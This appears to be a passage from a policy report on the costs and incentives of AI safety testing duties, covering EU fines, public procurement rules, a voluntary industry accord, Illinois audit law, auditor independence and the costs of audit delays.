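Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its recent rate of revenue, about $68 billion a year, Anthropic could be fined up to about $2 billion. If Anthropic thought it had a 10% chance of receiving that fine for skipping a required evaluation, the expected cost would be about $200 million. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is less than the earlier low estimate of the cost of one day's delay.

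A developer pays a fine of this kind for breaking the rules, not for causing harm. The fine can make running a required test cheaper than skipping it, but a developer that follows every rule and still causes a disaster pays nothing. The money also doesn't go to the victims.

Governments can also ask for more testing when they buy AI services. Article 68 of the EU's public purchasing law, Directive 2014/24/EU, allows an authority to compare bids by life-cycle cost. Suppose one AI service costs a city $1 million and another, which its supplier tested more, costs $1.2 million. If the city expects incidents to cost it $400,000 with the first and $100,000 with the second, the totals are $1.4 million and $1.3 million, and the second supplier wins the contract.

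Article 68 lets an authority include costs that fall on outsiders only if they are environmental and it can determine and verify their value in money. A city could therefore count the carbon emissions of a model's data centre but not the damage to a hospital that someone hacked with the model's help. It could instead award points for safety testing as part of a bid's quality, which avoids having to set a price directly, although the number of points sets one indirectly.

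American federal rules put more weight on how AI is used than on its lifetime cost. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. An executive order that July, on political bias in language models, did address one lifetime cost. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the order's rules, the supplier must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. A government could apply the same requirement to safety failures, so that a developer would pay part of its customer's cost of switching.

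### Outside audits

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

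In Gan's racing model, audits like these could reduce risk but would not slow the race. If they led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also race faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power and leaving less for customers. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so the companies may not be free to agree on such a limit themselves.

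Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The audits check compliance, so a developer that followed the required procedures could pass even if its tests had missed a serious fault.

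An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested pooled funding from the industry, or a rule that companies pay for audits but can't choose the auditor. AVERI itself takes no cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Mills reports distrust of some evaluators even without direct payments, because of their close ties to the industry and the funders they share with it.

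A pool need not burden developers heavily. A 0.1% levy on one company's annual revenue of $68 billion would raise $68 million a year, almost as much as METR raised in commitments from all its donors in half a year. The pool would also pay for tools that every developer needs but none wants to buy for its competitors, the same problem Tsoy's travel agencies have. Whoever manages the pool would still need to resist pressure from the companies that fund it.

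### Could a testing duty cost more than it saves?

The case against these duties is strongest when they make developers wait. Suppose a law required six developers to each delay three releases a year by two weeks for a level 1 audit. At $600,000 each, the 18 audits would cost about $11 million. At the low estimate of $8 million in lost profit a week, the delays would cost developers $288 million. If customers lost twice as much as the developers from using older models, the total would rise to about $875 million. To justify that, the duty would have to cut the yearly chance of a $30 billion disaster by almost three percentage points.

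Much of that cost disappears if the auditors do most of their work during training. Giving them access can also be inexpensive. MINT Research describes a trial in which AVERI tested a Google model without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's weights. Keeping both private added less than 5% to the computing cost, and the main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review. Requiring developers to admit auditors early could therefore pass a test that requiring a two-week wait would fail.

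A duty that applied to all developers would also cost each one less than the same delay would if it acted alone, because its rivals would have to wait too. That doesn't hold if the rivals are abroad or customers can switch to a free model the law doesn't cover. The duty might then move some of the risk to developers that test less.

Opponents can also point out that many of AI's benefits go to people other than the developer. If a new model helps researchers find a treatment six months sooner, the developer receives only a small part of the value, so it may already have too little reason to release quickly. Jones notes that his earlier work found fairly large risks worth taking if AI reduces deaths from other causes. A regulator that considers how many people a model might harm should also consider how many might be harmed by delaying it.

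Fixed costs also matter because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Exempting small companies spares them this burden, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous, particularly if the company publishes the weights. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that risk, but someone would first have to pay to find out which models cross it.
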